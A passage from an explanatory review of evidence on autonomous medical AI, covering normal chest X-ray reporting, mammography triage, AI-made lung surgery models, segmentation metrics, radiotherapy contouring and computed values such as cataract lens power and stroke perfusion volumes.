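Chest X-rays make up about 40% of diagnostic imaging, and many are normal. Oxipit, the company with the first European certification for autonomous chest X-ray reporting, sells software that looks for more than 75 kinds of abnormality. If the software rules all of them out with high confidence, it writes a normal report and removes the film from the radiologist's list. A radiologist reads everything else. Because the software only rules disease out, its dangerous errors are missed abnormalities on films that no radiologist reads.

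Oxipit claims a "specificity" of 99.9% for this. Companies and researchers in this field sometimes treat a normal film as the thing to be detected, so the claim presumably means that the software leaves 99.9% of abnormal films for the radiologist. Most medical papers call that sensitivity, which is also what the word means in the figures below.

A Danish study tested a commercial AI tool on the X-rays of 1,961 hospital patients, of which 1,231 showed something worth reporting. AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?* gives the results at three thresholds. The counts here are calculated from its percentages:

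| Sensitivity | Normal films cleared, of 730 | Abnormal films cleared, of 1,231 | Share of all films cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 179 | 1 | 9% |
| 99% | 344 | 12 | 18% |
| 98% | 385 | 25 | 21% |

Going from the strictest threshold to the middle one clears 165 more normal films, with 11 more misses. The next step clears only 41 more, with 13 more misses, which looks like a poor trade-off.

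The radiologists' original reports missed 158 of the abnormal films, far more than the AI did at any of these thresholds. But the AI's mistakes tended to be worse. When the investigators loosened its threshold until it missed as many films as the reports, its rate of critical misses was 2.2%, against 1.1% for the radiologists, according to HCPLive's *AI Tool Can Rule Out Unremarkable Pathology on Chest X-Ray*. Lead investigator Louis Plesner thinks radiologists avoid the worst errors because they know why the patient had the X-ray. In RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), a press release from a radiologists' society, he concludes that software issuing normal reports must be more sensitive than a radiologist, and he wants a prospective test before hospitals adopt it widely.

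Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, reviewed 11 studies and declared such systems ready for clinical use. The review's own table gives reasons for more caution. These six studies show the range, with percentages calculated from the table's counts:

| Setting | Share of films cleared | Abnormal films cleared by mistake | Abnormal films per 1,000 cleared |
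|---|---|---|---|
| Danish hospitals | 8.5% | 10 of 1,100 (0.9%) | 77 |
| Dutch hospitals | 53% | 18 of 225 (8%) | 20 |
| Singapore hospital | 29% | 299 of 12,711 (2.4%) | 50 |
| South Korea, health checks | 43% | 18 of 650 (2.8%) | 7 |
| United Arab Emirates, visa checks | 71.5% | 749 of 19,632 (3.8%) | 0.8 |
| India, general population | 99.8% | 1,011 of 3,033 (33%) | 1 |

The Indian system missed a third of the abnormal films, yet only one in 1,000 of its all-clears was wrong, because disease was rare in that population. In the Danish hospitals, where most films were abnormal, the software missed less than 1% of abnormal films, but a far larger share of its all-clears was wrong.

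Some of the review's numbers are unreliable. It gives 28% as the share of all films cleared in the Danish study, Plesner, Müller and colleagues' *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, but that is the share of normal films cleared. Vasilev and colleagues also had to reconstruct most of the counts from published percentages. For the one large study in routine practice, apparently their own, the reconstruction gave no false alarms among 315,201 normal films, which is hard to believe of any reader.

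*Large-Scale Study on AI's Impact on Identifying Chest Radiographs*, which covered 14,057 outpatients, looks more reassuring. The software cleared about 21% of films. It wrongly cleared 0.3% of all cases, including 0.06% (about eight patients) with significant findings. None of the wrongly cleared patients had a critical finding.

### What makers and radiologists want

British radiologists Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, think existing products could help with reporting delays in the short term, given strong safeguards, but they want the profession to agree first on what "normal" means. A film that is normal for an old man with chronic lung disease may not be normal for a healthy young woman, and studies disagree on whether harmless, long-standing changes count as normal.

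Even a correct reading of an X-ray may not show what the patient needs next. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal. A radiologist who has read the request can recommend the scan, but software that analyses only the image can't, so the referring doctor has to know that the result doesn't take the patient's history into account.

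British rules currently require a person to sign off each report. Peter Corscadden, Oxipit's chief executive, suggests that radiologists could sign the automatic reports. Unless they also looked at the film, the decision would still rest on the algorithm's finding, and looking would remove much of the saving. Corscadden makes a better argument when he cites a workforce survey as showing that a third of British radiology departments already issue automatic reports or leave some examinations unreported because they lack staff. For those films, as for the missed eye examinations, the fair comparison is between AI and no radiologist's opinion.

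Hospitals would also lose a routine way of finding mistakes, since they normally audit radiologists' reports against each other. Nash and colleagues propose that radiologists read a random sample of the films the AI has cleared. The sample would have to be large, because at the miss rate of the visa checks, 1,000 cleared films would contain on average fewer than one miss. By the 3/n rule, even a sample of that size with no misses would be compatible with a rate of up to three misses per 1,000 films. Reading the sample could also help radiologists stay familiar with normal films, which they would otherwise see less often. Patients may need persuading too. In a survey that Nash and colleagues cite, 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% supported autonomous AI.

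### Unread low-risk mammograms

The main prospective test in breast screening is AITIC, a trial in Córdoba, Spain, that applied two reading strategies to the examinations of 31,301 women between March 2022 and January 2024 (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026, *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*). In the first, two radiologists read every examination without seeing each other's opinion. In the second, the AI labelled low-risk examinations as normal and two radiologists read the rest with AI support (OncoDaily, *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*). The software was Transpara, which MASAI also used.

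The second strategy left about two thirds of examinations unread. According to the abstract on cancer.fr, it cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6% and found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.3 for double reading. It recalled 14.8% more women (95% confidence interval 9.0% to 20.6%), so it failed the trial's non-inferiority test for recalls.

Leaving mammograms unread can't have produced either increase, because it can only lose detections and recalls that radiologists would have added. Both increases must come from the third of examinations that people read with the AI's help, and they could hide losses in the other two thirds. To know whether the unread part is safe, a programme needs the number of cancers the ordinary readers found among the examinations the AI had cleared, not just the overall detection rate.

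The design makes such a count possible because two people also read every examination in the ordinary way, so no woman in the trial depended on the AI alone. Cancers that both strategies missed will appear only as interval cancers or at a later screen. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, which covers studies up to 2025, found no adequate evidence for AI as an autonomous replacement for radiologists. The Córdoba trial makes the idea more plausible, but the case for routine use depends on what happens to the women whose mammograms the AI clears.

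### Why eye screening got there first

Regulators accepted autonomous reading for diabetic eye disease early, even though IDx-DR's sensitivity of 87% is lower than that of most of the chest X-ray systems. IDx-DR has the advantage of looking for one disease above a defined severity, so investigators could agree on what counted as a miss. Calling a chest X-ray "normal" means ruling out dozens of diseases. Mammography also has a single target, but the signs are subtle, and earlier images often change the interpretation.

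The next step after an eye result is also cheap and easy to reverse. A positive result leads to an examination and a negative one to another photograph in a year, so there are further chances to detect a slowly developing disease. A woman cleared at breast screening also has a next appointment, though two or three years is a long time for a fast-growing tumour. A patient with a cough and a normal chest X-ray may have no further test planned. A hospital could make autonomous reporting of chest X-rays safer by restricting it to patients who will have another X-ray anyway, or by telling the referring doctor what to do if symptoms persist.

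In eye screening, the software also checks image quality first, and the clinic must retest or refer anyone who gets no result. Breast programmes need a similar rule, because the AI in the London and Aberdeen studies couldn't read every mammogram. Even a sharp image can show something the software wasn't built to recognise, and a quality check won't catch that.

AI-made plans for lung surgery meet none of these conditions. The software has to place every relevant vessel and airway correctly, the next step is an operation, and the team may have no warning score for identifying which scans a person needs to check.

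## Can a surgeon act on an AI-made plan without a second check?

A plan for removing a lung segment starts with a CT scan in slices about 1 mm thick. The software labels each voxel, one of the tiny blocks that make up the scan, as artery, vein, airway, tumour or other tissue. It then turns the labelled regions into surfaces that the surgeon can rotate on a screen. On this model, the surgeon chooses the segment to remove, the vessels and airways to divide, and the margin of healthy lung to take around the tumour. Errors can enter at every step:

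| Step | Possible error | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Scan | The patient moves, or a scan without contrast dye shows the vessels poorly | Anyone who opens the scan |
| Segmentation | The software omits a branch or labels a vein as an artery | Someone who follows the vessels on the scan |
| 3D model | Two vessels that only touch appear joined | Someone who compares the model with the scan |
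| Choice of cuts | The surgeon picks the wrong segment or too narrow a margin | A colleague who reviews the plan |
| Operation | The anatomy differs from the plan | The surgeon, on exposing the vessels |

A colleague who checks the plan against the model can judge only whether the cuts suit the anatomy in the model. If the software has left out an artery, the colleague could approve a plan that looks sensible but is wrong for the patient.

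Some checks in the operating room come too late to prevent a wrong cut. *Impact of patient-specific three-dimensional reconstruction on surgical planning and perioperative outcomes* (Liao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at a hospital in Guiyang, China. Surgeons in the trial divided a lung segment's artery, vein and airway before they inflated and deflated the lung to find the segment's boundary.

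Mank and colleagues cite earlier work by their own group in which adding a 3D model led surgeons to change about half of the plans they had made from the CT slices. In those patients, the decision depended heavily on the model, even though a surgeon had also looked at the scan.

The Korean study of 34 patients gives some idea of how often a reviewed model is still wrong. For each patient, the surgeon planned first from the CT slices and then from the AI-made model, which a surgeon and a radiologist had reviewed together. The planned number of arteries to divide matched the operation in 17 patients with the slices and 32 with the model. For veins, the figures were 21 and 31. Even after review, the model-based plan had the wrong number of arteries for two patients and of veins for three.

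The true error rate could be higher, because the surgeons knew the model's prediction when they operated. A surgeon who expects two arteries and finds two may stop looking for a third. Lee and colleagues also don't report how many models the reviewers corrected, so readers can't tell how much the review contributed.

Another group compared AI-made models with the anatomy that surgeons saw during operations. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Thoracic Surgery*, the software correctly identified at least 97% of segmental airways and more than 93% of segmental arteries and veins. If each vessel has a 93% chance of being identified correctly, and errors are independent, a plan that depends on three vessels would have all three right in about 80% of patients.

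### How a good score can hide a missing artery

Studies of segmentation usually report the Dice score, which measures how far the software's outline overlaps with a reference outline, normally one drawn by a person. It runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical outlines):

Dice = 2 × correct voxels ÷ (2 × correct voxels + added voxels + missed voxels)

Added voxels are those the software drew and the person didn't. Missed voxels are those the person drew and the software didn't. Suppose the arteries in a scan fill 10,000 voxels, and the artery that supplies the segment with the tumour fills 200 of them. Two programs outline the arteries:

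| | Correct | Added | Missed | Dice score | Artery to the segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 9,100 | 900 | 900 | 0.91 | Complete |
| Program B | 9,500 | 500 | 500 | 0.95 | Missing |

Program A follows every branch but is slightly off along the vessel walls, which hardly matters to a surgeon. Program B is more precise along the walls but omits the one artery the surgeon needs to find. Program B still scores higher because that artery takes up only 200 voxels, or 2% of the total.

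The Dice score also counts added and missed voxels equally. The Rotterdam software had Dice scores of 0.91 to 0.92, but its sensitivity was only 0.84 to 0.86. For the right lung's arteries, a Dice score of 0.91 and a sensitivity of 0.84 imply that the software missed about 16% of the artery voxels, while about 99% of the voxels it marked were artery. This is a rough calculation from averages, but it means nearly all the errors were omissions, which are the errors a surgeon is least likely to notice on a model.

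Software for the heart's arteries shows the same pattern. *Beyond Volume Overlap* (2026) found that a segmentation model with an average Dice score of 0.81 on 200 scans missed more than a third of the thinnest branches. Those branches have so little volume that missing them barely affects the score. *MS-DKC* (2026), a paper on designing segmentation software, adds that a good average can hide repeated failure on rare structures. In lung surgery, those would include the unusual arteries for which a surgeon most needs a model.

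Surface distance instead measures how far apart two outlines are. For each point on either outline's surface, it is the distance to the nearest point on the other's. The largest of these distances is the Hausdorff distance. If program B omits an artery 2 cm long, the far end of that artery may lie nearly 2 cm from anything the program drew, so the Hausdorff distance would be large.

But one stray voxel can also produce a large distance, so many studies, including *Putting the Segment Anything Model to the Test with 3D Knee MRI* (2025), report the 95th percentile, which excludes the largest 5% of distances. If the missing artery makes up 3% of the surface, all of its points may be among those 5%, and the measure can miss it as the Dice score does. Surface distances are also harder to compute than overlap, and *MeshMetrics* (2025) warns that researchers have paid little attention to whether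 programs compute them correctly and consistently.

Measures that count branches come closer to what a surgeon needs. *High Accuracy Pulmonary Vessel Segmentation for Contrast and Non-contrast CT Images* (2025) measures how much of the vessels' centre lines the software found, so a thin branch counts as much as a thick one of the same length. Clinicians also graded how many levels of branching were present and whether the result was good enough for planning an operation. A team would still want to know how often the software omitted or mislabelled an artery, vein or airway that the surgeon had to divide or preserve.

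### Surgeons with and without the model

In *Artificial intelligence driven 3D reconstruction for enhanced lung surgery planning*, Chen, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested whether surgeons plan better with an AI-made 3D model. Ten thoracic surgeons planned 140 past operations from three Chinese hospitals, once with the model and once with ordinary CT slices, at least four weeks apart. Half of the surgeons started with the model. For each operation, the surgeons identified the arteries, veins and airways that mattered and chose what to remove. Three senior surgeons had established the correct answers from the scans, hand-made 3D models, and videos and records of the real operations.

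| | CT slices | With AI-made model | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structures identified correctly | 78% | 87% | 41% |
| Correct choice of operation | 77% | 85% | 35% |

A case had about nine structures to identify, so by these figures surgeons misidentified about two per case without the model and one with it. With the model, choices that would have removed the wrong lesion fell by 73%, and choices with too narrow a margin fell by 51%. Choices that would have removed too much lung barely changed. Typical planning time fell by 63 seconds, or 25%, to about three minutes.

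This is good evidence that a surgeon plans better with the model than with CT slices alone. But the study had no radiologist in either arm, so it doesn't show what a hospital where a radiologist checks each model would lose by dropping that check. A surgeon working with a radiologist might do better than a surgeon with AI, and a surgeon with both might do better still.

Chen and colleagues argue that the model has little potential to mislead, because it shows anatomy for the surgeon to interpret instead of giving a verdict. That argument holds for a crooked vessel or an implausible junction, which a surgeon may question, but it is much weaker when the model leaves out an artery. They also warn that the model could mislead surgeons about which operation to choose, especially for patients who might need only a segment removed.

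The surgeons were fully confident in 54% of their anatomical answers without the model and 72% with it. That is a rise of 18 percentage points, while their accuracy rose by nine. Confident answers were more often correct, so some of the extra confidence was justified. Still, a team that relies on surgeons to call a radiologist when they feel unsure should expect fewer calls once the surgeons have the model.

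The surgeons also agreed with each other more often when they used the model. This was partly because they were right more often, but surgeons who look at the same model can also agree because they repeat its errors. A second surgeon who uses that model to review the plan is therefore less independent than one who reads the scan.

The surgeons rated the model after each use and were dissatisfied in 14 of 1,400 ratings. Six of the complaints concerned structures hidden by the tumour, four concerned the outermost branches, and two concerned veins that the software had labelled as arteries. Surgeons can complain only about errors they notice, so the 99% satisfaction rate is a poor measure of hidden errors.

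Infervision, which makes the software, partly funded the study and used it in its application to register the product in China. Some of the surgeons who took part were also authors. The study included few cases with the rarest variants, and Chen and colleagues are collecting a separate set of such cases.

### What happened in the operating room

A better plan may not lead to a better operation, because surgeons correct most planning errors once they see the anatomy. The Guiyang trial tested this by randomly assigning 144 patients to planning with CT slices or with a 3D model, made with software from the same company. The operating team reviewed each model before surgery. Unexpected events during the operation were much less common with the model:

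| | CT slices (72 patients) | 3D model (72 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Injury to a vessel | 6 | 3 |
| Wrong vessel or airway divided | 8 | 0 |
| Unplanned extra tissue removed | 8 | 2 |
| Any of these | 22 | 5 |
| Safe margin around the tumour | 67% | 85% |
| Complications within 30 days | 12.5% | 13.9% |

The part of the operation that depends most on the anatomy took 20 minutes less with the model, although the whole operation took about the same time in both groups. The surgeons knew which method they had used, and the groups differed somewhat. In the CT group, 25 patients had poorly separated lobes, which probably made their vessels harder to reach, compared with 15 in the model group. But senior surgeons did more of the operations in the CT group.

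The control group had a high error rate, with a wrong cut in 8 of 72 patients, so the benefit could be smaller at a hospital where surgeons already make fewer such errors. The model group had no wrong cuts, but it was small. By the 3/n rule, that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%.

Earlier studies suggested that models also reduce complications. *Three-Dimensional Reconstruction and Virtual Simulation of Patient-Specific Anatomy for Procedural Planning* pooled ten studies with 1,424 patients and found that 3D planning was associated with about half the odds of a complication. Liao and colleagues point out that most published studies are retrospective, so the patients whose surgeons used models may have differed from those whose surgeons planned on slices. Their own trial found no such reduction, though it was too small to rule one out.

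Lee and colleagues compared their patients with earlier ones whose surgeons had used other 3D software. This would be a useful comparison between two kinds of model, but the figures in the paper's text and tables don't match. Average blood loss with the new system is 111.7 mL in the text and 10.0 mL in the table, so these results are best left aside until someone corrects them.

The trial and the pooled studies support giving surgeons a 3D model. But they compare having a model with not having one, so they don't show whether the model is safe to use unchecked.

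### Software compared with radiologists

Researchers have compared software directly with radiologists in breast and kidney surgery. *An AI Digital Twin Compares Favorably to Radiologists for Landmark Identification* (2026), a conference abstract by the software's developers, covers 267 patients with early breast cancer. The program builds a 3D model from an MRI scan and measures the tumour and its distance from the skin, nipple and chest wall. Its measurements of the tumour's longest dimension differed from the reference by 1.27 cm on average, while the radiologists' measurements differed from one another by 1.02 cm.

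The software's average error was about a quarter larger than the difference between radiologists. The developers call the two figures comparable because they are of the same order of magnitude, but an error of 5 cm would also meet that standard. The average also doesn't show whether the software overestimated a tumour's length, which could lead the surgeon to remove healthy tissue, or underestimated it, which could lead the surgeon to leave cancer behind.

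The abstract also gives a surface Dice score of 0.92, which is roughly the share of the two surfaces that lie within a set distance of each other. A tumour's length depends on its two ends, so a mismatch in a small part of the surface can cause a large error in length.

*Automated vs. manual segmentation for small renal mass imaging* (McAlpine, Mirajkar and colleagues, 2026) compared outlines of small kidney masses that a radiologist, a urologist and an AI model each made on the same 39 CT scans. Two other radiologists then rated the outlines without knowing who had made them.

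| | AI | Radiologist | Urologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical time per scan | 2.5 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 13.3 minutes |
| Average rating out of 5 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| Rated fit to use unchanged | 42% | 16% | 7% |

The AI did best on average, but it missed one mass completely and made large errors on two others. In one of those, it outlined the solid part of a tumour but left out most of the fluid-filled part, so its Dice score against the human outlines was 0.1. The two people's outlines of that tumour agreed well, with a score of 0.87. A surgeon who followed the AI's outline could have badly underestimated the tumour's size.

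Three serious failures in 39 scans is a rate of 8%, and the real rate may be higher because the study left out patients with conditions such as polycystic kidneys. The AI may also have had an advantage in matching the radiologist's outlines, because he had outlined both the test scans and the hospital's training scans, so the AI had learned partly from his work.

McAlpine and colleagues recommend that clinicians routinely compare the AI's outline with the scan and the radiology report. This check is quick for a kidney mass because the report normally gives its location and size. A chest CT report doesn't normally list every branch of the lung's arteries, so checking a lung model requires someone who can trace them.

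### Implants and written plans

Surgeons have more opportunity to correct an error in a plan for a joint replacement. In templating, a surgeon or a program lays outlines of implants over an X-ray or CT scan to choose their size and position. During the operation, the surgeon usually tries a temporary component before fixing the final one. If the software's planned size is too large, the surgeon can feel that it doesn't fit and use a smaller one, though a slightly wrong angle may be harder to notice.

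One way to test templating software is to count how often it predicts the implant the surgeon uses. But a surgeon who knows the prediction may choose that size when two sizes would fit, which makes the software look more accurate. The comparison is more informative if the surgeon doesn't see the prediction, or if the investigators also judge the implant's fit and position afterwards.

Some newer systems write the plan as text. *Evidence-Grounded AI for Musculoskeletal Care* (2026) describes OrthoPilot, which Li, Zhang and colleagues developed at a Shanghai hospital. It uses a language model that looks up the patient's scans, tests and records, searches guidelines and research, and recommends what to do from admission to rehabilitation. For operations, it recommends details such as the surgical approach and how to fix a broken bone.

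Thirty orthopaedic doctors tested OrthoPilot on 1,870 complex cases, working on each with and without its help. At least three senior surgeons scored each surgical plan without knowing whether OrthoPilot had contributed. With its help, junior doctors' average score rose from 5.8 to 6.7 out of 10, and the share of low-quality plans across all doctors fell from 25% to 15%. A plan counted as low quality if its score fell in the range of the worst quarter of unaided plans. Despite this clear improvement, about one plan in seven was still at a level that a second surgeon might well have questioned. The study had no arm in which a second surgeon reviewed the plan.

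In another part of the research, OrthoPilot alone scored 80.0% across 11 tasks on past cases. Doctors with at least 25 years' experience scored 65.4% alone and 76.0% with its help. In several of the imaging studies described earlier, doctors also improved with AI but did not match the AI alone.

For open-ended tasks such as surgical planning, the score in that comparison measures how many of the expected elements a plan contains, based on the patient's record and criteria set by doctors. OrthoPilot scored 78% for surgical planning in a test of this kind. Such a score has a weakness similar to the Dice score's, because a plan can contain most of the expected elements and still omit the instruction to stop a blood thinner. A plan can also lose marks for a reasonable choice that differs from what the hospital did.

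The hospital then randomly assigned 8,240 inpatients to ordinary care or care with OrthoPilot. With the system, patients had shorter stays, each bed served 9.7% more patients over eight months, and doctors and nurses reported less work. Patients were also more satisfied with the information they received. Doctors made all final decisions. The trial measured hospital efficiency, doctors' workload, nursing work and patients' experience, so it can't show whether operations became safer.

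### What radiotherapy teaches about unedited outlines

Radiotherapy is the nearest comparison for surgical planning because in both, software outlines anatomy on a scan and the treatment follows the outline. In radiotherapy, a clinician reviews the software's outlines of the tumour and nearby organs, corrects them where necessary and approves them. A planning program then works out how to deliver a high dose to the tumour while sparing the organs.

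Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy-Change-Aware Bidirectional Selective State-Space Memory for Clinically Deployed Thoracic Radiotherapy Auto-Contouring*, tested chest contouring software with 17 cancer doctors in Bangladesh and 305 cases. Contouring took 75% to 80% less time with the software. The junior doctors' overlap with the reference rose from 0.861 to 0.925, measured on a stricter scale than the Dice score. The software also scored 0.925 without any editing.

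The juniors may have accepted nearly everything, or their changes may have brought no overall improvement. Their review added nothing measurable to the average overlap, but it could still have added something important, because restoring a small missing piece of tumour hardly changes that average.

A department that uses such software can count how many contours its clinicians leave unedited, but that count doesn't show how many were right. If they leave 80 of 100 untouched, all 80 may be right, or ten may have errors that the clinicians overlooked because they were busy or trusted the software. An edit doesn't prove that a contour was wrong, either, since some clinicians adjust contours to suit their own style. McAlpine and colleagues' rating scale has a separate grade for contours where the only changes are unnecessary ones like these.

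The share of contours that clinicians leave unedited is a good measure of how much work the software saves but a poor measure of its safety. Checking whether unedited contours are accurate requires someone to redraw a sample without seeing the software's version. If a department dropped the clinician's review because 80% of contours needed no changes, it would lose the corrections to the other 20%.

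Even a real difference in the outline may not harm the patient. The dose falls steeply at the edge of the treated area, for example from 60 to 30 gray (the unit of radiation dose) over one centimetre, or 3 gray per millimetre. If the contour of the spinal cord stops 3 mm short on the side facing the tumour, the omitted strip could then receive up to 9 gray more than the edge of the contour. The same error on the far side, where the dose is low and nearly constant, would make almost no difference to the dose in the omitted strip, but it would affect a Dice score about as much.

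A department can measure this by keeping the treatment plan made from the unedited contours and calculating the dose it gives to contours that a clinician has drawn independently. The planning program's own report won't show that the software left out part of the tumour, because the program calculates the dose only to the part it was given and can report that the whole target is covered. Similarly, every distance and margin in a surgical plan can be correct for the lung model it was made on, even if that model is missing an artery.

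Radiotherapy has one advantage over surgery because many patients are treated in sessions spread over several weeks. A team that finds a wrong contour after the first few sessions can correct it for the rest.

### Can software check the segmentation?

If it takes too long for a physician to review every outline, another program could select the ones that need review. Breast-screening services use scores in a similar way to choose mammograms for a second reader.

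Software that estimates its own uncertainty can help clinicians concentrate on the cases where its confidence is low. The program that Ahmed and colleagues tested gives a confidence value for each voxel, and these values remained well calibrated on patients from a fourth hospital that had supplied no training data. But averaging confidence over a whole scan can hide a missed artery, as average overlap can. A few hundred uncertain voxels where the artery should be would barely lower the score for the case. For surgery, the program would need to flag uncertainty about individual vessels, and it could still assign high confidence to an error in one of them.

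Another way is to compare two programs. In *Eliminating Physician Dependency Bottlenecks in Automated Segmentation Quality Assurance*, Jockisch, Bramlet and Sedighi trained segmentation models on separate sets of data and measured how closely the models' outlines of the same scan agreed. They then trained another program to predict from this agreement whether a physician would accept the outline.

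Physicians had judged only 52.7% of 402 outlines clinically accurate, although the Dice scores had suggested about 90%. The automated check predicted the physicians' verdict with an accuracy of up to 82%. Suppose a hospital applied it to 1,000 outlines with the same mix, 527 good and 473 bad. The check would get 180 wrong. If it wrongly passed only a tenth of the bad ones, the result would be:

| | Check passes it | Check sends it to a physician |
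|---|---|---|
| Good outline | 394 | 133 |
| Bad outline | 47 | 426 |

Physicians would have 559 outlines to review instead of 1,000, but about one in nine of the unreviewed outlines would be bad. The abstract describes the false-positive rate as low without giving a number, so the true figure could be higher or lower than in this example. If the segmentation software were better, fewer bad outlines would go unreviewed.

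Jockisch and colleagues also found no significant difference between how well their check and the Dice score predicted the physicians' verdicts. This is an achievement because their check, unlike the Dice score, doesn't need a human outline for comparison. But the Dice score is a modest standard, since it had badly overstated the share of usable outlines.

Checking one model against another works less well the more often they make the same mistakes, as with two human readers. If both models omit a thin artery because it is faint on the scan, they agree, and the check is likely to pass the outline. Training them on different data should reduce the number of shared mistakes but can't make a faint artery easier to see. A hospital could measure the problem by counting how often both models made the same mistake in outlines that a physician had rejected.

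### The missing comparisons

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Volumetric Radiology AI in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models*, suggest judging a study by whether its design and its test match its claim. The Chinese reader study and the Guiyang trial meet that standard for the claim that surgeons plan better with a 3D model than with CT slices. Showing that a surgeon can use the model without a second check would require a study that gives every surgeon the same model and varies only whether it gets a second check, and none of the studies above did that.

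The most important gap in the evidence is patient outcomes. None of these studies compared injuries, wrongly divided vessels, incomplete tumour removal or later recurrence between patients whose AI-made plans had a second check and patients whose plans did not. A trial comparing them would need thousands of patients if serious planning errors are rare, as the earlier calculation showed.

The reader study compared working with and without the model, but it did not test whether the order of reading matters. Surgeons who read the scan before opening the model may catch omissions they would miss if they started with the model. There is also no direct comparison of a radiologist and a second surgeon as the checker. Their strengths may differ, with radiologists better at following a vessel through the slices and surgeons better at seeing which error would change the operation.

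Hospitals that already check their models could start with a simpler count, in which reviewers record each correction and the operating surgeon then notes whether it was right. If the Korean study had included this count, it would have given a first estimate of how many errors a second check catches and how many of those would have changed the operation.

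## When does a computed number decide whether or how to operate?

Nobody has shown that a surgeon can safely use an AI-made lung model without a second check, but surgeons in other fields already act on computed values that no colleague recalculates. The most familiar example is the power of the artificial lens in cataract surgery.

### Lens power in cataract surgery

A cataract is a clouding of the eye's lens. The surgeon replaces the cloudy lens with an artificial one, and a formula gives the power it needs, in dioptres, from measurements of the eye. SRK, an early formula, uses only the length of the eye and the focusing power of the cornea, the eye's clear front surface:

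lens power = A − 2.5 × eye length (mm) − 0.9 × corneal power (dioptres)

A is a constant for each type of lens. If A is 118.4, the eye is 23.5 mm long and the cornea has a power of 43.5 dioptres, the calculated lens power is 118.4 − 58.75 − 39.15 = 20.5 dioptres. If the measured length were 0.4 mm too short, the formula would give a lens one dioptre too strong.

The first patient to receive a lens implant, in London in 1949, ended up about 18 dioptres short-sighted (Stopyra and Grzybowski, 2025, *Innovations in Intraocular Lens Power Calculation*). In a modern ten-year NHS series, 62% of 8,943 eyes finished within half a dioptre of the target and 89% within one dioptre.

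Surgeons came to trust the formulas because every operation tests them. A few weeks after surgery, someone measures what glasses the patient needs, and the difference between that measurement and the prediction is the formula's error for that eye. Surgeons can use these errors to adjust the constant for their own lenses and instruments. A wrong result can also usually be corrected with glasses, contact lenses or, in bad cases, another operation to exchange the lens.

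The known errors come partly from the measurements and partly from the final position of the new lens, which nobody can measure beforehand. The calculation is hardest for short eyes. *Comparison of IOL power calculation formulas in short eyes* explains that small errors have a larger effect in these eyes and that patients often end up unexpectedly long-sighted.

The choice of statistic can hide errors too. If a formula left every eye half a dioptre too long-sighted, the standard deviation of its errors would be zero, which looks perfect. Stopyra and Grzybowski describe a newer measure, the square root of the average squared error, which would be 0.5 dioptres in this case.

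Surgeons rely on computed lens powers, although they don't agree on the best formula. Several recent formulas use machine learning, but they aren't clearly better. The first version of one, Karmona, was trained on only 386 eyes, mostly of ordinary length. Stopyra and Grzybowski also object that many studies compare new formulas with old ones instead of the best current ones. In its review *May 2025 surveillance of cataracts in adults* (2025), NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England, proposed no change to its advice on formulas because the new evidence was insufficient.

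A second person is still useful for checking that the patient, the eye, the measurements and the lens in the box match. HFMA's *NICE update*, from an association of health-service finance staff, reports 19 wrong lens implants in England in 2016/17, and NICE's cataract guideline has a section on preventing them.

Quick feedback also helps only if someone collects it. According to the Royal College of Ophthalmologists' *RCOphth NOD National Cataract Audit Year 8 data*, the British audit reports loss of vision and tears in the capsule that holds the lens, but not how far each eye's result was from its target. Its data are also more consistent for operations than for the period afterwards. A hospital that wants to know how well its formula works may therefore have to collect those results itself.

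### Brain volumes before clot removal

In a severe stroke, a clot blocks a large artery in the brain. In a thrombectomy, a specialist removes the clot through a catheter, which can save tissue that is short of blood but still alive. Software estimates the amount of this tissue from a perfusion scan, a series of CT images that follows a dye through the brain. It usually counts tissue as already lost (the "core") if blood flow is below 30% of normal, and as endangered if the dye is delayed by more than six seconds.

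The DEFUSE 3 trial, published in 2018, used these volumes to select patients treated six to 16 hours after they were last known to be well. The core had to be smaller than 70 ml, and the whole region with delayed dye had to be at least 1.8 times as large as the core and at least 15 ml larger. A patient with a 20 ml core in a 90 ml region qualified, but one with a 60 ml core in a 100 ml region didn't, because the ratio was only 1.7.

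In the trial of 182 patients, 45% of those who had a thrombectomy could live independently three months later, compared with 17% of those who had drug treatment alone. DAWN, which combined the core volume with age and the severity of symptoms to select patients, had similar results (49% against 13%). Both trials tested thrombectomy together with the volume measurements used to select patients, so the measurements didn't have to be exactly right as long as the selected patients did better with a thrombectomy.

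The core volume is a rough estimate that agrees fairly well with MRI on average but can be off by tens of millilitres in an individual. Soon after a stroke, the software may count tissue that can still recover as lost. If the patient moves or the dye injection is badly timed, the volumes can be meaningless. A narrowed artery in the neck can also delay the dye and make the endangered region look too large.

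A doctor therefore looks at the maps and the other scans before acting. The specialist also checks the artery on an X-ray with dye before removing a clot, and can stop if there is none. A patient whom the software wrongly excludes has no such safeguard.

The DEFUSE 3 entry rule left out people who could have benefited. SELECT2, a trial published in 2023, enrolled 352 patients with large areas of damage, and thrombectomy raised the share who regained independence from 7% to 20%. DEFUSE 3 had shown that the treatment works below its 70 ml limit, but it enrolled nobody above the limit, so it couldn't show that the treatment fails there.

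### Blood flow calculated from CT before bypass surgery

In a coronary bypass, the surgeon uses grafts to carry blood around narrowed heart arteries, and has to decide which arteries need one. A narrowing that looks severe may hardly restrict the flow. To measure its effect, a cardiologist can pass a pressure wire beyond the narrowing and divide the pressure there by the pressure in the aorta. The narrowing usually counts as significant if the ratio is 0.80 or lower. Software can estimate this ratio from a CT scan by outlining the arteries and simulating the flow through them, so an error in the outlines can make the estimate wrong.

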